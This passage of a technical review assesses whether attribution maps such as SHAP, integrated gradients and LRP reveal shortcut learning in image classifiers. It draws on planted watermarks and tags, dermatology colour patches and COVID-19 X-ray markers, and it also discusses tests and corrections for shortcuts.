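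Most of the other methods fit this account. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the difference from a baseline, and it reversed for the confounded and balanced networks but showed no clear shift for those trained without watermarks. The ε version of LRP also reversed. It has no explicit baseline, but in networks of this kind it behaves much like multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient, which amounts to using a baseline of zero. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel values, and it didn't reverse. The αβ version of LRP didn't reverse either, and the formula doesn't explain why.

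The formula explains the direction of the change better than its size. If all pixels had equal weights, attributions would be proportional to brightness, and adding the watermark would raise the relative importance for cats by 0.42, as it does for the raw pixel values in the ordinary encoding. With GradientSHAP, it rose by 0.76 for the confounded networks, 0.67 for the balanced ones and 1.22 for those trained without watermarks. The networks were apparently also more sensitive to the watermark's pixels than to others. Sharp edges could cause this in all three groups, and learned reliance on the watermark could add to it in the confounded networks.

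Clark and colleagues describe GradientSHAP as highly sensitive to raw pixel values. This is accurate for a baseline of zero, where brightness matters because it is the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a white baseline and the ordinary encoding, by the same formula, dark marks should stand out and light ones should fade. Checking this would not require retraining the networks.

Every test photograph existed with and without the watermark, so the copy without it could have served as a more informative baseline for the copy with it. Pixels outside the watermark would then match the baseline and get zero attribution. The signed attributions inside it would add up, apart from sampling error, to the change in output that the watermark causes, which should be close to zero for a balanced network. An analyst who hasn't noticed a marker cannot construct this baseline, but it would be a good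 check in a controlled experiment.

A second experiment by Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with overall lightness as the planted shortcut. They darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images. Networks trained on these images had an AUROC of 0.97 on test data with the same pattern and only 0.64 on data where lightness was unrelated to the class. The researchers encoded the images as hue, lightness and saturation, which let them measure the attribution to lightness. Four of the five methods gave lightness more attribution in lighter images and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned. For GradientSHAP, this is again the expected result of a zero baseline. The fifth method, Deconvolution, gave lightness more attribution in both darkened and lightened images, but only for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

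Both experiments used absolute values, which limits what their results show about SHAP in general. If 1,000 watermark pixels each have an attribution of 0.001 and another 1,000 have −0.001, their sum is 0 but their absolute values add up to 2. A balanced network that subtracts the watermark could easily produce such a pattern. The warning is still relevant to the many people who look at maps of absolute values. But KernelSHAP and the partition explainer mask a whole region at once, so opposite effects within it can offset each other before the region gets its value. Clark and colleagues tested neither method, and they used only simple convolutional networks. Their results are strong evidence against using a GradientSHAP map with default settings to judge what a network relies on, but much weaker evidence about methods that mask regions.

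### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Clark and colleagues describe their study as the first controlled study to test the usual interpretation of such maps against these alternatives. Adebayo and colleagues had already made the central comparison in 2022, between maps from classifiers that relied on a marker and maps from classifiers that did not.

The experiments used X-rays of hands, which the classifiers sorted into five age categories, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers planted one of three artefacts in a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To test whether a classifier relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. A classifier counted as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of these images switched to the artefact's class. It counted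 as normal if, for every artefact and class, fewer than 10% switched.

The four attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The study did not test any SHAP method. It compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images:

| Measure | Maps it compares | Meaning of a high score |
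|---|---|---|
| Known signal | A relying classifier's map of an image with the artefact, and an ideal map that highlights only the artefact | The method points to the artefact |
| Cause for concern | Maps of an image without the artefact, from a relying and a normal classifier | The maps give no warning |
| False alarm | Maps of an image with the artefact, from a relying and a normal classifier | The normal classifier looks as if it relied on the artefact |
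| False alarm, ideal map | A normal classifier's map of an image with the artefact, and the ideal map | The normal classifier appears to use only the artefact |

The table below gives the scores for the tag. The first three columns show the range for gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and the last shows guided backpropagation for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

| Measure | Hands | Knees | Dogs | Guided backpropagation |
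|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |
| False alarm, ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

The first and last rows are the most useful pair because they compare both kinds of classifier with the same ideal map. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, classifiers that relied on the tag scored 0.71 and normal ones scored 0.76, so the normal classifiers' maps looked slightly more like a tag detector's than the real tag detectors' maps did. With integrated gradients on hand X-rays, the classifiers that relied on the tag scored much higher than the normal ones, 0.67 compared with 0.46. The seriousness of false alarms therefore depends on the method and the images,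 even for the same kind of tag.

The blurred background was much harder to find. Known-signal scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, even though the classifiers passed the same test for relying on it. These figures need some caution, because another table in the paper's appendix lists much higher scores, 0.49 to 0.92, for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The direction of the result matches what Zhou and colleagues found for artefacts other than watermarks.

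### Do maps give a warning when the artefact is absent?

The cause-for-concern measure is meant for an analyst who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal the problem in this situation, but their own numbers are hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

On the paper's scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and above 0.75 high similarity. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients have nine cause-for-concern scores between them. Seven are in the weak range, and the other two, 0.41 and 0.42, are just above it. A high score means that the maps give no warning, so these low scores should count in the methods' favour. The classifiers that relied on the tag and the normal classifiers produced quite different maps, even for images without the tag. Only guided backpropagation,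 at 0.64 to 0.75, clearly fits the paper's conclusion.

The paper also argues that the methods are more prone to false alarms than to real warnings, because the false-alarm scores are usually higher than the cause-for-concern scores. This reverses the meaning of the cause-for-concern score, since a lower score means a stronger warning.

The conclusion may still be right, because an analyst has only one classifier and cannot compare its maps with those of a normal counterpart. A map can look different without looking wrong, and it cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image. But two normal classifiers trained from different random starting points might also produce maps with a similarity of only 0.35. If so, we could not infer anything about the tag from the low scores. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, so they could have measured the similarity between normal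 ones.

Their user study avoids this difficulty by asking people. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

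| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Relying classifier, no warning | Relying classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who saw only predictions had little reason to doubt the faulty classifier, and their median rating for it was 4 with or without a warning. Participants with SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, or "undecided". Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that this is not a rejection, and only participants who had both TCAV scores and a warning went as low as 2. But among people without a warning, the drop from 4 to 3 was statistically significant compared with the control group, and the median for the normal classifier stayed at 4. The maps therefore seem to have made people somewhat more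 cautious about the faulty classifier in particular. A median of "undecided" would still be a poor safeguard when deciding whether to use a classifier in a hospital.

TCAV's advantage depends on someone thinking of the tag, because a user has to collect examples of a concept before testing it. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise that, to confirm reliance on a visible marker with attribution maps, an analyst should explain images that contain the marker and choose the output for the class that goes with it. An analyst who explains only untagged X-rays, or only the "normal heart" output of a classifier with a separate output for each class, may miss the tag even with a method that can detect it.

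### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They asked whether maps contain any information about a shortcut, even if a person cannot recognise it. They replaced the person with a second network, a detector that predicts from an explanation whether the classifier behind it relies on an artefact. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy on explanations from classifiers not used in its training, so 0.5 is chance.

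The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from relying classifiers, a detector that knows nothing has an average loss of 1 bit. The lowest loss that any detector can achieve is

1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if relying and normal classifiers produce the same distribution of maps, and 1 if their maps never overlap. Real detectors often fail to get close to this minimum, and a few confident mistakes can make their loss very large, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

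The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, and the artefacts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each artefact, the experiment used 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. The detector was trained on 70 of each and tested on the other 30 of each. The attribution method was integrated gradients, not SHAP.

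| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unaffected images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

"Unaffected" images did not contain the artefact and belonged to a class that never appeared with it. On these images in 3dshapes, the detector still recognised the classifiers that relied on the artefact almost every time, although a person would see nothing suspicious in their maps. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut for one class can change how a network processes other classes.

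This doesn't contradict the user study, since maps can contain information that people fail to notice. But the shortcut wasn't truly unknown to the detector, which had learned from the maps of 70 classifiers with the same artefact. An analyst who has a single classifier and no idea what might be wrong with it has no such examples. The score therefore measures what could be extracted from the maps under ideal conditions, and the artificial images probably made this easier than X-rays would have.

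Cardozo and colleagues also found that the similarity measures in the earlier study barely distinguished heatmaps of pure noise from a set of ideal heatmaps. On the known-signal measure, noise scored 0.965 and the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000. Noise scored 0.996 on both cause for concern and false alarm, slightly higher than the ideal heatmaps' 0.991 and 0.990. The divergence score separated the two clearly, at 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for the ideal heatmaps.

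Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had reported similarities below 0.005 for unrelated images. The scale of the maps could explain such a discrepancy. For two unrelated noise maps with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, SSIM is roughly

c / (2σ² + c),

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, typically 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.3 the similarity is 0.005, and with σ = 0.001 it is 0.998. Maps with very small numbers therefore look alike to this measure whatever they show. A similarity of 0.7 means little unless the researchers also report what random maps would score after the same scaling.

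### What would settle the question for region-masking SHAP

These results and Sun and colleagues' good results for SHAP's partition explainer could all be correct, even though they seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues scored only X-rays on which the artefact changed the predicted class, so they hardly tested for false alarms. Their artefacts were also easy to see. Clark and colleagues warn that a method that highlights anything conspicuous will do well in such a test, and recommend planting features that blend into the image.

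There is a theoretical reason to expect fewer false alarms when SHAP masks regions. The null player property guarantees a value of zero for a region that never changes the output, however bright it is. But a classifier that ignores the tag on complete X-rays may still react to it when most of the image is hidden. Suppose its output for an enlarged heart is 0.9 with or without the tag, 0.1 for a completely black image, and 0.5 for a black image on which only the tag is visible. The tag's Shapley value is

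½[(0.5 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.9)] = 0.2,

and the heart's is 0.6. The tag gets a quarter of the total, which is a false alarm. If the fill were ordinary tissue and the tag had no effect on it, the tag would get zero. The rate of false alarms may thus depend on the fill as much as the rate of detections does.

A decisive experiment could use the networks designed by Clark and colleagues, whose code is public. One would first record how much the watermark changes each network's output for each photograph, which measures reliance directly, then run the partition explainer on the same photographs with at least two fills, such as black and Telea's interpolation, and add up the signed attributions in the watermark area. The photographs should include some on which the watermark doesn't change the predicted class. With 1,440 test photographs in two versions, 15 networks, two fills and 500 evaluations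 per map, this would take about 43 million model calls, which is feasible for networks this small.

The experiment should also include a faint watermark, and the networks should be trained to rely on it as much as on the bright one. If SHAP values depend on salience, the bright watermark will get similar values from confounded and balanced networks, and the faint one will get small values even from networks that rely on it. If SHAP values depend on how much a network relies on the watermark, they will be close to zero for balanced networks and will follow the measured change in output for confounded ones, whatever the contrast. If a result holds with one fill but not the other, then neither Sun and colleagues' favourable verdict nor Clark and colleagues' unfavourable one applies to SHAP as a whole.

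## Shortcuts found in medical image classifiers, and how they were confirmed

Nobody knows in advance what a correct map should highlight in a real medical image, unlike in an image with a planted watermark. Someone has to edit the images or change the training data to find out whether the classifier relies on a highlighted region. In three well-known cases, two with skin images and one with chest X-rays, researchers varied widely in how thoroughly they ran these checks.

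### Dark corners on skin images

Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 classifiers to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The images came from HAM10000, a public collection of magnified skin photographs. The classifiers shared one architecture but differed in their training samples and settings. Their mean AUROC was 85%, similar to other published classifiers for this task.

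The researchers explained a random selection of these classifiers with KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM. Most of the maps were too coarse to show anything clinically meaningful, but several highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. The published example compares two classifiers, each with an AUC of 85%. One correctly recognised a melanoma with a confidence of 0.999. The other mistook a melanoma for a mole with a confidence of 0.996, and both of its maps highlighted the corners.

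Young and colleagues checked that the maps were reasonably stable. Maps from two KernelSHAP runs on the same classifier and image had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.92. Maps from three classifiers with the same AUC differed by about 20% on this measure, so sampling error probably does not explain the whole difference. Randomizing some of a classifier's weights also changed its maps.

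The finding rests on maps alone, and none of these checks tests whether the corners influence the prediction. The paper does not state the fill used for KernelSHAP. A black fill would have given black corners a value of zero, so the fill was probably lighter, and the classifier may have responded to the fill itself. Grad-CAM does not mask anything, so its agreement with KernelSHAP is some evidence that the fill didn't cause the highlight.

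Young and colleagues published their trained classifiers, so this would be easy to test directly. If the second classifier treats dark corners as a sign of a mole, darkening the corners of other melanoma photographs should lower the probability of melanoma it outputs.

### Coloured patches beside harmless lesions

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, ran this kind of test on another artefact without using attribution maps. They took 21,804 images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection of skin images. A coloured patch, used to calibrate colours, appeared beside 8,973 of the 19,298 benign lesions and none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest.

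The researchers removed the patches with a generative inpainting network that they had trained only on skin images without patches. They enlarged the available masks first, because the masks did not always cover a whole patch and the network might have used the leftover pixels to restore it. They also cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones, leaving out images where the patch overlapped the lesion. Finally, they inpainted the patches in the training data and trained a second classifier on the result.

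| Test images | Correct, original classifier | Correct, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their own patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same images, patch inpainted | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, unchanged | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Inserting a patch raised the share of malignant lesions that the original classifier missed from 11% to 81%. Nauta and colleagues also inpainted the area that each patch had covered. This had little effect, so the patch itself, not the loss of the skin underneath, caused the errors.

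The retrained classifier is a useful control because it never saw a patch in training and so cannot have learned that patches mean "benign". Inserting a patch still made it miss many more malignant lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patch was an off-distribution input for this classifier. On average, insertion changed the predicted probability by 0.46 for the original classifier and 0.21 for the retrained one. If both classifiers respond similarly to unfamiliar objects, nearly half of the original effect did not come from the learned shortcut. The remaining effect of about 0.25 is close to the difference between the two classifiers when patches were removed (0.27 − 0.04 = 0.23).

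The two groups of benign images differed in more than the patches. The retrained classifier was right on 99.9% of those with patches but only 58.6% of those without. Nauta and colleagues think patches may occur more often beside lesions that are clearly benign. Alternatively, the images with patches may share another sign of their origin, such as the lighting, which would remain after the patches are removed.

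The researchers found a second possible shortcut by accident. While inpainting random areas to check their method, they saw that covering a ruler marking lowered the predicted probability of cancer in a few images. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in this collection, so they could be a shortcut in the opposite direction.

### Text and arrows on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Their datasets often took images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from elsewhere, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, who co-created SHAP, examined several of these classifiers. The Allen School (2021), Lee's department at the University of Washington, reports that the classifiers relied on features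 such as text markers and ignored clinically significant signs.

Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the classifiers did worse on new datasets, which led the researchers to look for the reason. Some of their attribution maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. Someone who had seen only a few of these maps could easily have concluded that the classifiers were sound.

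The researchers also transformed the X-rays with generative networks and edited some by hand. A generative network that turns "negative" X-rays into "positive" ones may only have learned how the two groups of images differ. In that case, its changes show what a classifier could exploit, including differences nobody had thought of. Edits by hand are a better test of whether the classifier relies on a feature, because the experimenter decides exactly what changes.

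The evidence for shortcuts in the COVID-19 classifiers is much stronger than the evidence for the dark corners, because it combines a drop in performance, maps and edited images. The evidence for the coloured patches is also strong, but Nauta and colleagues could start by editing images only because they already knew what to look for.

### From single maps to a claim about the classifier

A few striking maps do not show how often a classifier relies on a marker. Averaging the maps pixel by pixel works only if the marker is always in the same place. If a watermark can appear in any corner, the average spreads its attribution over all four. Clustering the maps with SpRAy is also sensitive to position. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024) applied SpRAy to handwritten digits placed in different corners, and SpRAy grouped the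 images mainly by corner.

Their alternative is to name the regions and count by name. A segmentation network divides each image into regions with labels such as "tree" or "watermark". The method edits one region at a time, for example by blurring or inpainting it, and checks whether the predicted class changes. The counterfactual frequency of a label l is

CoF(l) = the number of regions labelled l whose editing changes the predicted class,

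added up over all images. A counterfactual frequency table lists the labels with these counts, usually as percentages.

A shortcut that appears in few images can look unimportant when its effect is measured over all of them. Hinns and Martens trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, after adding watermarks to 10% of the horse photographs. Removing watermarks changed the prediction in 1.2% of all images, which ranked watermarks seventh among the labels, behind trees (5.3%), grass and fences. But only about 5% of the images had a watermark. Among the images where the segmentation network found one, removing it changed the prediction in 24.5%, the highest share of any label. The equivalent share for trees was 16.3%.

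The lead was narrow, however, with banners at 23.8% and rocks at 21.7%. The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because Hinns and Martens inpainted the watermarks but blurred most of the other regions. The general segmentation network they used has no label for watermarks, so they had to prompt a second network with the word "watermark", which an analyst who didn't suspect watermarks would not have done.

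The method also worked on an untampered ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When Hinns and Martens replaced the water in photographs of rowing boats with generated grass, the predicted class changed for 68.8% of the regions labelled "river" and 71.5% of those labelled "sea". These figures may overstate the classifier's reliance on water, because the generator sometimes also altered the people's faces or wrote text on the grass.

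Counting class changes is easy to understand but loses information. If removing a tag lowers the probability of an enlarged heart from 0.95 to 0.55, the count stays at zero. It also stays at zero if an X-ray has two tags and either alone is enough to produce the prediction, because the method edits only one region at a time. SHAP values avoid both problems to some extent. An analyst could label the regions in the same way and, for each label, report the average SHAP value over all images that contain it. This would summarize the maps in a claim such as "the tag adds 0.3 on average, and more than any other region in 70% of tagged images". The claim would still depend on the fill, and without a false alarm rate it would not establish that the classifier relies on the tag.

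### Four tests for a suspected marker

Once an analyst suspects a particular marker, four tests can confirm that the classifier relies on it. They are most useful in the order below, which starts with the one that takes the least work.

**Inserting the marker** into images that lack it requires no fill. The images should come from the class that does not normally have the marker, so that the output has room to change. As the coloured patches show, a classifier may also respond to the marker just because it is unfamiliar. Pasting a neutral object of the same size into the same place gives a rough estimate of this effect, and testing a classifier trained without the marker gives a better one.

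Insertion can miss a shortcut if the pasted copy differs from the real marker, such as in sharpness or position. It is also hard to apply to features that are not separate objects. For example, Hinns and Martens mention body position as a known shortcut for COVID-19, but it cannot be pasted into an X-ray.

An analyst can check whether the fill caused a change in output by removing the suspected shortcut with two fills that have different weaknesses. For a white tag in a dark corner, these could be Telea's interpolation and a patch from an untagged X-ray. If the output changes by about the same amount with both, the fill is unlikely to be the cause. If only one fill changes it, the analyst has learned something about that fill but little about the tag. The coloured patches have passed a loose version of this test. Nauta and colleagues report that Bissoto and colleagues had earlier covered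 the patches with black and also found that classifiers relied on them, though the two groups tested different classifiers.

The analyst should also apply each fill to a marker-free area of the same size. When Nauta and colleagues inpainted random areas in images without patches, the share of malignant lesions that the original classifier recognised fell from 90.2% to 87.0%. A change of a few percentage points after removing a marker could therefore come from the inpainting.

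Removal often has a smaller effect than insertion. Removing the coloured patches changed the predicted class in 21.1% of benign images, while inserting them changed it in 69.5% of malignant ones. This is partly because the classifier was already extremely confident about the benign images. Suppose a marker lowers the log-odds of cancer by 2 in every image. Removing it from an image with a cancer probability of 0.01 raises the probability to only 0.07, still clearly benign. Inserting it into an image with a probability of 0.50 lowers the probability to 0.12, which changes the prediction from cancer to benign at the threshold of 0.4 that Nauta and colleagues used. Comparing log-odds instead of predicted classes avoids this distortion.

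Removing a feature can also fail to reveal a shortcut if another feature can substitute for it. For example, the typical brightness of a hospital's images may identify the hospital as reliably as its tag does.

**Testing on data where the marker and the label are independent** shows how many mistakes a shortcut causes in practice. Edited images show only that the classifier responds to the marker. The test needs unedited images of sick and healthy patients, each with and without the marker. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier on microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. In the training data, 98% of the images with cancer came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy ones from the other. The classifier was right on 99.0% of the validation images, which had the same pattern, but only 55.3% of the test images, in which colour and diagnosis were independent.

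The rare combinations limit this test. With 40 tagged images of healthy hearts and an accuracy of 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%. In the ISIC images, no malignant lesion has a patch, so the test can't cover that combination. Data from another hospital can help, but a fall in accuracy there could also come from different scanners or patients. A classifier that relies on the marker can also pass if the other hospital uses the marker in the same way, as with the "PORTABLE" tag.

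The analyst removes the marker from every training image, trains a new classifier in the same way and repeats the other tests. If the response to the marker largely disappears, the original classifier had learned that response from the training data. Two training runs never produce exactly the same network, so the analyst has to train each version several times before interpreting small differences.

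Retraining on inpainted images can create a new shortcut. If only benign images had patches, only benign images will contain inpainted areas, and the new classifier might learn to recognise those. Nauta and colleagues saw little sign of this, but suggest inpainting random areas in other images if it happens. The new classifier may also rely on another shortcut that the analyst hasn't noticed.

Retraining does not guarantee a better classifier either. On images without patches, the retrained classifier of Nauta and colleagues recognised 86.8% of malignant and 58.6% of benign lesions, compared with 90.2% and 53.7% for the original. It missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, roughly as the original would have done with a higher threshold. Removing the shortcut made the classifier safer when a patch appears beside a cancer, but did not improve its ability to distinguish malignant from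 benign lesions by the skin alone.

### Does finding a shortcut lead to a working correction?

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested five ways to correct a classifier that has already learned a shortcut. They grouped images by their combination of class and shortcut, such as healthy tissue in the first hospital's colours. Most of their training sets had only 800 images, with as few as eight in the rarest group.

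Four of the methods require each image to be labeled with its group. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from every group. Group DRO retrains the whole network, with extra weight on the groups where it makes the largest errors. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction.

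The fifth method, CFKD, does not need group labels. It alters training images until the classifier changes its prediction, then asks an expert whether the correct label has also changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

The researchers ran the four methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels found by SpRAy. The attribution maps came from a variant of LRP, not from SHAP. The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups for two medical datasets. In the first, the shortcut was the colour of the tissue images. The researchers used a version of this dataset in which half of the healthy images but only 2% of the cancer images came from the second hospital. In the second, the task was to determine the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the shortcut was their size. This shortcut arose naturally,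 since the researchers used the follicle images as they were.

| Correction | Tissue, true labels | Tissue, labels from maps | Follicles, true labels | Follicles, labels from maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 81.8% | 77.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% |
| Group DRO | 81.0% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% |
| P-ClArC | 81.5% | 76.5% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 75.1% | 75.8% | 79.8% | 68.8% |
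| CFKD (no labels needed) | 75.4% | 75.4% | 83.9% | 83.9% |

Most corrections helped when they used the true labels, but they usually helped much less when they used labels from the maps, and RR-ClArC made the follicle classifier worse in that case. The follicle test set had only about 150 images, so small differences in its results mean little.

CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine versions of the five datasets. This result probably makes the method look better than it is. Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a second classifier that they had trained on data without the shortcut, and anyone with enough of that data could train a sound classifier directly. A human expert would not need the data, but would have to judge thousands of altered images, since the method generated four for every original.

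The maps often failed before the correction, when they were used to label which images contained the shortcut. In one dataset of faces, the shortcut was a watermark that was bolder on smiling people. SpRAy identified 30 images as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six were. For several other versions, the researchers could not get usable labels. In the tissue images with the stronger link between colour and diagnosis, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that partly covered a few of them. The bar appeared only on healthy tissue, so it could have been a shortcut too, but correcting for it would have left the reliance on colour unchanged.

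Even with correct labels, choosing the best version of a corrected classifier was difficult. Most validation sets had only two images from each rare group, so accuracy on each group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Several settings that looked best on these images did poorly on the test set.

A hospital tag should be easier to deal with than a colour cast or the size of a follicle, because once an analyst knows about the tag, a person or a simple detector can label the images that have it. The labels then don't have to come from attribution maps, so the results with true labels are more relevant.

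*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares methods that prevent a network from learning shortcuts during training, using about 100,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert, about 60,000 eye scans and a set of handwritten digits. One simple method shows the network rare combinations of disease and shortcut more often. The best results came from combining this with feature disentanglement, which divides the network's internal description of an image into one part for the disease and another for the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between them.

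Müller and Berens also found that the networks' internal representations differed in ways the accuracy figures did not capture. A corrected classifier can therefore score well and still contain information about the shortcut. Repeating the insertion test after a correction shows whether that information still affects the output.
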